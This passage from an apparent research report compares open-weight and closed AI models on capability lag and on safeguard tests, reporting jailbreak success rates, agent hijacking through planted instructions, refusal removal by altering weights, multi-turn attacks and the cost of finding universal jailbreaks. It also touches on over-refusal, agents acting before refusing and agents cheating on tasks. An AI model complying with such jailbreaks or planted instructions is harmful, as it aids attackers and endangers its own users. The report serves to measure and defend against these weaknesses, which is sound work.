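Part of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek could pick benchmarks on which its model did well, whereas CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had results. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a fault in CAISI's set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public mathematics test, but lost by 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose questions are not public.

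The 17-benchmark study whose threshold method is described in the previous section found the same pattern across many models. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A likely reason is that their developers train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or do not fully remove the test questions from their training data. If so, the lag on private benchmarks is a better guide to how the models will handle unfamiliar work. The lag on real tasks could be even longer, because developers also prepare their models for the kinds of task found in private benchmarks.

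Private tests, however, can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and still found a lag of eight months, so poor hosting probably does not account for most of the difference.

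Another source of disagreement is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, can matter much more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long the cyber tasks they can complete would take a human expert, and it puts GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. GPT-5.3-Codex at first managed tasks of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens. Task length has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than the measured lag.

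Such differences distort the lag mainly when they favor either open-weight or closed models. When UK AISI raised its limit for all models from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. However, UK AISI did not try to find the best settings for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

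Comparisons at equal token limits also don't account for price. One run of the corporate network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. More attempts would help with tasks the model sometimes completes, but not with steps it can never complete.

Estimates also differ in which closed models they include. Raschka counts only those that anyone can use. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The lag is longer if measured from that limited release than from the first equally capable model available to the public. No estimate includes models that companies have kept entirely to themselves, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing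 models than any of these figures suggest.

CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open-weight ones. In 2026 this made little difference, because the best closed models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese. The two comparisons would give different results if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released the best open-weight model.

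### Whether the lag is shrinking

The evidence does not show that the lag in general capability has steadily narrowed or widened. There is moderate evidence that the lag in cyber capability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

In *Prediction*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On December 3, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Mozilla's trend lines show task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up within about 11 months, but this forecast is also unreliable because small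 changes in either doubling time would move the date a long way.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI's overall scale | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Dborin's average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months (2024) | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
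| Raschka's release-day lags | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026) and 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from April to June 2026) |

The rise on Epoch AI's index is small and may come from a change in method. CAISI's two results are only two months apart and cover different companies' models, so the fall from eight months to six could be due to the timing of individual releases. The 17-benchmark study found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had been growing since, on both public and private tests. Its data do not include the strong open-weight releases of the second half of 2026.

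UK AISI's cyber comparison is better evidence of a trend because the institute used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. But the later figure comes from only two open-weight models. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 does not show that the lag has grown again, because it comes from a different index and probably includes several weeks after the model's release.

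The choice of benchmarks can also create a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every generation of models with the same benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. Once closed models approach 100% on an old test, open-weight models can catch up on that test without catching up on harder ones.

Faster progress at the frontier has also increased the number of points that each month of lag represents. Bogaart and colleagues report that the top score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, that rise would have taken more than a year, but it took less than seven months. Epoch AI's periodic recalculations have moved some scores by two or three points, too little to explain the change.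 At the new pace, a four-month lag amounts to about nine points instead of five.

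## Tests of the safeguards of individual open-weight models

Testers have published far less about the safeguards of open-weight models than about their capabilities. Results from September 2025 to October 2026 suggest that newer models usually refuse openly malicious requests but rarely refuse the same kind of work when the request states no malicious purpose.

### DeepSeek and Kimi, September 2025 to May 2026

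In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using obviously malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for public jailbreaks, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

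CAISI also measured agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on frontier American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. Unlike jailbreak tests, which measure the harm a model's users could do to others, hijacking tests measure the danger to the users themselves.

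The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as political framing, but the comparison groups models by country, not by whether their weights are open. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, has open weights. If it was among the models that complied only 5 to 12% of the time, an open-weight model could already resist common jailbreaks about as well as closed ones in 2025. DeepSeek's poor result would then have more to do with how it trained its models than with publishing the weights.

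In its next evaluation, in November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it rated the most capable Chinese model at the time of release. CAISI published results on capability, adoption and political censorship, but none on misuse. The censorship results can't substitute for misuse results, because a model can follow a government's line on politics and still help with a cyberattack. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also omitted misuse, covering only capability and cost.

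Ten days later, FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which tested the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers added jailbreaks, it complied 98 to 100% of the time in every subject.

The three jailbreaks took the researchers between 15 minutes and two and a half hours each. The quickest had already been shared on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked on V4 Pro unchanged. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but in this test V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

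UK AISI found that V4 Pro's refusals were also inconsistent. The model occasionally refused the institute's narrow cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. A refusal rate based on single attempts can therefore make a model look better protected than it is. For example, a model that refuses a task half the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 1 in 32 chance of refusing five times in a row.

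### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17. The assessment is the most detailed public test of a single open-weight model's safeguards, and its results differ sharply by type of misuse.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | Sent 30 requests, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
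| Exploit development | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked them with and without a public jailbreak | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | Used the best of 31 attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Ran an automated search for attacks on each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

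The 30 cyber requests covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and avoiding common defences. Much cyber work is also useful to defenders, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose to make refusal clearly the right response. For each model, it then chose the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI counted how many answers complied fully and checked how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer each one contained. The best jailbreak tended to lower the level of detail in GLM-5.2's answers. FAR.AI, by contrast, found that V4 Pro remained fully useful under attack, though it used different jailbreaks and developed two of them itself.

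The ten exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A security researcher might reasonably ask a model to do the same thing. With only ten tasks, a model that refused 26% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none, so the test rules out only frequent refusals.

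In biology, GLM-5.2 gave more detail than the American models as well as answering more often, though CAISI did not grade accuracy.

These results suggest that open-weight models first get the safeguards that protect their users or inconvenience few of them. GLM-5.2 did well at resisting hijacking, which threatens the people who use the model, and at refusing openly malicious requests, which few ordinary customers make. Refusing exploit development would inconvenience more customers, since security professionals build exploits to test their own systems. The developer of a closed model can block this work for the public and allow it for vetted customers. Refusal training in downloaded weights cannot reliably do this, because the model cannot check who is using it. Z.ai therefore had a practical reason not to restrict exploit development, although the tests cannot show whether it chose this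 deliberately.

According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use knowledge has both harmless and harmful applications). These results look worse than CAISI's, but the two testers probably agree on cyber. SaferAI was comparing what models could do, so its cyber tasks were probably closer to CAISI's exploit tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 refused, than to the 30 openly malicious requests.

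The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, so it must have withheld some answers. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's dual-use questions were milder than CAISI's. If so, GLM-5.2 withholds answers to some of the more sensitive biology questions but gives many that Claude and GPT models would withhold.

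### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3's safeguards did no better than GLM-5.2's on exploit development. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that they did not stop the model from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they published no results for openly malicious requests. Kimi K3 may refuse those as often as GLM-5.2 does.

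Z.ai's preparation of GLM-5.3 was the most publicized in this group because the model's weights came out after a two-week delay. Anthropic tested the model the following month. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks this range down. Anthropic tried three methods, with 50 trials of each:

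| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Result with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 64% | Refused |
| Controlling part of the model's own output | 92% | Impossible through Anthropic's API |
| Altering the weights | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

Claude's refusals were therefore tested only against prompting. Anthropic's control over access protected Claude from the other two methods, but that does not show how well Anthropic trained the model to refuse. With 50 trials, the 64% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 76%, so prompting worked at least half the time but clearly less often than the other methods.

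GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before Anthropic altered its weights and 2 to 12% afterwards. Its scores on science questions did not fall. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to make the change. Someone who wanted to misuse the model might not need to spend anything, since other people had put modified versions online within days of its release.

The security company Irregular tested the official, unaltered weights of GLM-5.3 in 13 offensive scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to plan and carry out multistage attacks on simulated networks, and Pogorelec reports that it refused none of the scenarios. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore did not make the released model refuse this kind of work. The delay may have improved other refusals, but finding out would require testing versions from before and after it.

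### Comparing models with and without filters

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared closed models that had their filters on with open-weight models that had none. Whether this comparison is fair depends on its purpose.

| Purpose of the comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against someone who only writes prompts | Public version, with filters | Downloaded weights, no filters | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
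| Protection against someone who can also alter weights | Public version, with filters | Altered weights | Anthropic on GLM-5.3 |
| Quality of refusal training | Filters off | No filters | None |
| Safety of each developer's own service | Public version, with filters | Developer's API | FAR.AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no closed model |

CAISI's approach is fair for estimating risk from people who choose between a closed model and a downloaded one. If anything, it understates the risk from open-weight models, because it assumes that nobody alters them.

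The same approach is an unfair way to judge whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because a filter can block an answer that the closed model itself would have given. It is also a poor guide for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 behind its own filters, or for someone who uses Z.ai's hosted version. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs could produce different results, especially for safeguards.

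FAR.AI used DeepSeek's API, so its researchers faced any filters that DeepSeek applied there. They still achieved success rates of 98% or more.

In CAISI's capability tests, the closed models ran without filters but kept their refusal training, so the results give some indication of how well refusal training works alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, so refusal training did not keep either from building parts of working exploits. Much of closed models' protection against this kind of misuse probably comes from their filters. GLM-5.2's refusal training may be little worse than theirs in this area, in which case better refusal training would not be enough to close the gap.

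Skilled attackers can still get past the filters on closed models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 only with public jailbreaks, which OpenAI is most likely to have blocked already. Closed models may therefore have a smaller advantage against skilled attackers than they had in CAISI's tests.

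### How much the testers' interests matter

Anthropic sells a competing product and does not publish its own weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic's report calls for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors and omits Z.ai's two-week delay. The report also describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before anyone altered it. That description is reasonable only if a meaningful safeguard must survive changes to the weights, or at least a simple prompt.

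Irregular tested the unaltered weights and found no refusals, which supports Anthropic's main finding. CAISI and UK AISI had seen similar behavior in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These testers used different tasks, so a flaw in one test would not explain their agreement.

CAISI has a political incentive to find faults in Chinese models, so its favorable findings on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and public jailbreaks are more convincing than unfavorable ones would have been. But CAISI based these findings on attacks that were already public, except for an automated search for hijacking attacks. FAR.AI's experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that an hour or two of work on new jailbreaks could have produced a less favorable result.

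### Whether newer models are better protected

The tests used different requests, jailbreaks and grading, so their percentages cannot be read as a trend. The drop from 94% for R1-0528 to 64% for GLM-5.3 does not show that safeguards improved, because CAISI used a common jailbreak on individual requests, while Anthropic ran simulated scenarios. The kinds of failure are easier to compare.

| Model | Openly malicious requests | The same with jailbreaks | Cyber tasks with no stated malicious purpose |
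|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (2025) | No figure | Answered 94% | No figure |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Refused all | Complied 98 to 100% of the time | Refused occasionally |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Refused most | Refused most | Refused none of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not tested | Not tested | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Refused over 90% | Complied in 64% of prompting trials | Refused none of 13 |

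The best evidence of improvement comes from CAISI's July assessment of several models on the same tests. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was only two months older. The difference seems to be due more to the developer than to the release date. DeepSeek's safeguards showed little sign of progress, since a jailbreak for V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro.

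These results suggest a safeguard lag of roughly ten months for Chinese open-weight models on openly malicious requests with public jailbreaks. GPT-5, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, came out in August 2025. GLM-5.2, the first Chinese model in these tests to refuse most such requests, came out ten months later. The lag could be shorter, because none of these tests covered Kimi K2 Thinking's safeguards, and it might have refused most such requests earlier. For open-weight models from any country, the lag could be close to zero if gpt-oss refused most of them in 2025.

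Safeguards against exploit development show no sign of improvement. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all failed to refuse it, and each was better at it than the one before. The missing safeguard, which mattered little in a weaker model, therefore became more dangerous with each release.

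## Benchmarks that compare refusal robustness across many models

Safety benchmarks send the same requests to many models and grade every answer by the same rules, so their scores are easier to compare than the results of separate tests. On these benchmarks, the best closed models are far better than open-weight models at refusing dangerous requests, but some closed models do no better than open-weight ones. Few of these benchmarks have existed long enough to measure a safeguard lag.

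Until recently, developers mostly chose their own safety tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that tests of leading models used only 12 of them. To address this, the team ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. There are now many more such comparisons, but according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the field still has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

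### Why refusing everything must not win

Benchmarks can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often it answers harmless ones, and how well its refusals withstand jailbreaks. The harmless requests are there because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

| Hypothetical model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score with refusals counting double | Score with refusals counting triple |
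|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| Careful | 90 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| Permissive | 60 | 100 | 80 | 73 | 70 |

A ranking based only on harmful requests puts the useless model first. Averaging the two scores puts it last, unless refusals are weighted heavily enough to move it ahead of the permissive model. Publishing both scores lets readers apply their own weights.

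Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark, from June 2025, shows this trade-off in real models. It has 500 prompts in which experts used jailbreak tactics to seek help with weapons, terrorism or crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For every harmful prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, so that graders could judge how useful the answer would be to a criminal. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, tested 26 models, including these four:

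| Model | Weights | Risk score (0 to 100, lower is better) | Over-refusal score (0 to 100, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | Closed | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 78.1 | 0.06 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was much closer to it than to the other two closed models. The way the experts wrote the prompts probably didn't cause DeepSeek's poor result. Prompts tend to work best against the models they were developed on, and about four-fifths of the models the experts tested their tactics on came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

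### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A version of FORTRESS is now one of five parts of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the company launched on December 1, 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), three other parts also adapt public benchmarks: CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. The company built the fifth part itself to test whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. The index covers 56 models and has a separate ranking for open-weight models. It averages refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight.

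The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the right response easy to define, but the index probably leaves out the largest known weakness of open-weight models. GLM-5.2, for example, could do well on this index even though it refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

Some of the companies involved also have models to promote. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks the index is based on, with support from others including Reflection, an American company that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November.

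### Refusals by the model and blocks by the interface

A closed model's user may get no answer because the model refused or because an API filter blocked the exchange. How a benchmark counts these blocks can decide which model looks safer. For example, if a closed model's API blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model itself refuses 20 of the remaining 40, it scores 80% if blocks count as refusals and 50% if blocked requests are excluded. An open-weight model that refuses 55% would be well behind on the first count and slightly ahead on the second.

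Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated misuser would face. It also separately analyzes whether each refusal came from the API or the model. Ubicloud, a cloud company, leaves blocked requests out of its scores and reports that open-weight models match the frontier baseline on standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence that open-weight models are equally protected, partly because leading models now score so high on some of those benchmarks that the results barely distinguish them.

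*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, gives the clearest example of a filter changing the result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous questions when first tested in the spring of 2026, and 73.5% of the same questions on July 2. None of the refusals in the first test came from the API, but almost all of those in the second did. The model's results on harmless questions changed by at most about two points.

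### Direct questions about dangerous biology

BioTIER also compares open-weight models with closed ones on the same questions. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the project's funders included several AI companies. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. Three other AI models judged whether each answer contained the requested information. If it did, it counted as compliance even if it came with warnings.

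| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Closed | about 9 to 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best among the open-weight models but refused fewer than half of the harmful questions. The leading models also refused more of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, whereas most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of its needless refusals were on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as biosafety, rather than on biology in general.

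Almost every model was weak on the same dangerous theme, which SecureBio has not named. Most models answered every question on it, and it accounted for over 40% of the mistakes made by the four most cautious models.

The benchmark does not check whether answers are correct, so a low score shows that a model is willing to help, not that it is able to. It also uses no jailbreaks, so a model that refuses 96% of direct questions might refuse far fewer from a persistent user.

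### Jailbreaks and long conversations

Persistence matters a great deal. In November 2025, Cisco's security researchers tested eight open-weight models with single-message attacks and with conversations that led up to a harmful request over several messages. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, report the following success rates:

| Open-weight model | Single message | Conversation |
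|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% |

The average attack success rate across the eight models rose from 13% for single messages to 64% for conversations, and the ranking of the models changed. Single-message attacks succeeded slightly less often against Qwen3-32B than against Gemma 3 1B, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more than three times as often against Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest of the eight, so its lower rate in conversations may partly reflect a failure to follow long exchanges.

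Chang and colleagues suggest that the differences come from developers' priorities, since Meta and Mistral leave much of the protection to the companies that build on their models. Cisco sells such protection and ran the tests with one of its own products. Cisco tested no closed models, so its results cannot show whether closed models lose less of their resistance in long conversations.

The results for gpt-oss-20b show the risk of comparing percentages from different benchmarks. The model withstood 94% of Cisco's single-message attacks but refused only 37% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, which included no jailbreaks. Many of BioTIER's questions read like ordinary scientific queries, which may make them harder to recognize as dangerous.

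The security company Gray Swan tests open and closed models with single messages and conversations. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and gives the probability that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For biology, that probability is 2.9% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models.

If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 11 on Gemini 4 Neon, though the developer of either model could ban the account before then.

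Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions. In its November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia usually publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, but those scores reflect how an agent treats its own user's instructions, so they are not evidence about safeguards against misuse.

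### Models that act

Refusing in words is a weaker safeguard when a model can also use tools. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking of agents on December 3, 2026. From 180,000 real conversations, it chose 735 requests that a model should refuse, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models working in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection.

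On average the models carried out about 15% of the requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's general index, had the second-lowest at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%.

The share of requests that a model carried out at least once in five runs was higher, at 28.8% on average and 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on each run, it would have carried out about 95% of the requests at least once. It must therefore have refused some requests quite consistently, and repeating those requests would not be enough to make it comply.

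A model's first step strongly predicted whether it would comply. When a model began by using a tool, it complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it began by replying in text. In 29.5% of cases, a model ended by refusing but had already taken some action, which a grader who read only the final message would have missed.

Arena has not yet tested closed models in this way, though it plans to. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 open and closed models as agents. The models took unsafe actions much less often when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, but even frontier models still took them when refusing was the only safe choice.

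### The price of a jailbreak

To measure robustness, researchers at FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards, broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them. They then estimated how much money an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

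FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four closed models, tested with several hundred thousand prompts.

| Closed model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber alone |

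If testing one candidate costs $2 and one candidate in 50 works, an attacker will spend about $100 on average to find one that works. If 1,000 candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work, so the average cost would be at least $667. A cost based on a search that found nothing is therefore a minimum, as is the waiting time so far for a standard that no model has yet met.

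The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a refusal rate, because readers can compare it with an attacker's budget. But the cost depends on the attack toolkit. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Only the first person to find a jailbreak bears this cost. Once it is published, anyone can reuse it for free until the developer blocks it, and it keeps working on downloaded weights.

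FAR.AI's leaderboard has no open-weight models yet. If it added them, the realistic price of bypassing a model's refusals would be at most the cost of removing them by altering the weights. For GLM-5.3, that limit would be about $4,400, the amount Anthropic spent on compute to remove its refusals, even if finding a jailbreak by prompting alone cost $14,000.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows that a model with a high refusal rate on the leaderboard can still be vulnerable to attack. It refused 73.5% of BioTIER's dangerous questions in early July, but in late July FAR.AI reported bypassing its safeguards for less than $300. FAR.AI may have run its tests before Google added the new filter, which would explain part of the difference.

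### Which closed models to compare with

Since closed models differ this much, the safeguard gap depends on which one is the baseline. Marshall and colleagues tested leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI twice, in May and on July 2, 2026. Comparing each round with gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model in their study, gives three very different gaps.

| Closed baseline | Refusal rate in May | Ahead of gpt-oss-120b by | Refusal rate in July | Ahead of gpt-oss-120b by |
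|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four | 95% | 48 points | 95% | 48 points |
| Median of the four | 74% | 27 points | 71% | 24 points |
| Weakest of the four | 46% | −2 points | 52% | 5 points |

In May, gpt-oss-120b was slightly ahead of the weakest closed model. By July it was behind all the closed models, although its weights had not changed. A different closed model was now the weakest, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved by 28 points while GPT-5.5 had fallen by 15. Grok 4.20 fell by 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the only closed model whose score stayed the same.

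The best-protected closed model shows what protection is technically possible, and the median closed model shows whether open-weight developers are keeping up with normal industry practice. To estimate the added risk from releasing an open-weight model, it is best to compare it with the least protected closed model of similar capability, since a misuser could already use that one. If an attack that costs $58 to find works on Grok 4.5, an equally capable open-weight model with poor refusals adds less danger than a comparison with Claude would suggest.

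It still adds some, because xAI can fix Grok's weaknesses and the opportunity may not last. A weak closed baseline also makes the safeguard lag shorter, because the lag would shrink if closed models' safeguards got worse, even if open-weight safeguards didn't improve.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models do little in practice to stop a misuser while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The results for single questions support this. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and the most permissive combination of models answered only 388. The argument is weaker for the most advanced help, since DeepSeek-V3.1 is far less capable than the closed models that refuse, and its answers may be less accurate or useful.

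### Access and the cause of weak safeguards

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against inferring from these rankings that publishing a model's weights makes its refusals weak, or that developers who publish weights care less about safety. It recommends reporting a model's access conditions separately from its measured behavior.

BioTIER's results support that advice. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and closed GPT-5 mini, released in the same week of August 2025, refused 47.1% and 46.9% of the dangerous questions. Refusal rates ranged from 6% to 47% among open-weight models and from about 10% to 96% among closed ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28%, while Claude Opus 4, released on the same day, refused just over 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this kind of contrast to Anthropic's policy of applying its strictest protections to its most capable models.

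How models are grouped can also create or hide a gap. *AURA-Eval* counts GLM-5.1 as a frontier model because of its capability, although its weights are open. The open-weight average therefore leaves out one of the strongest open-weight models, and differences between the two groups may come partly from capability.

How users access a model limits what its developer can do about a weakness. Google improved Gemini 3.1 Pro with a filter it controls, but the developer of a downloaded model has to train better refusals into the next release. Developers can do this if they choose to. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the company's own results, says that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, far more than any open-weight model in SecureBio's study. In a broader set of tests, the report says, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered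 only 81.5% of harmless ones.

### What a time series would need

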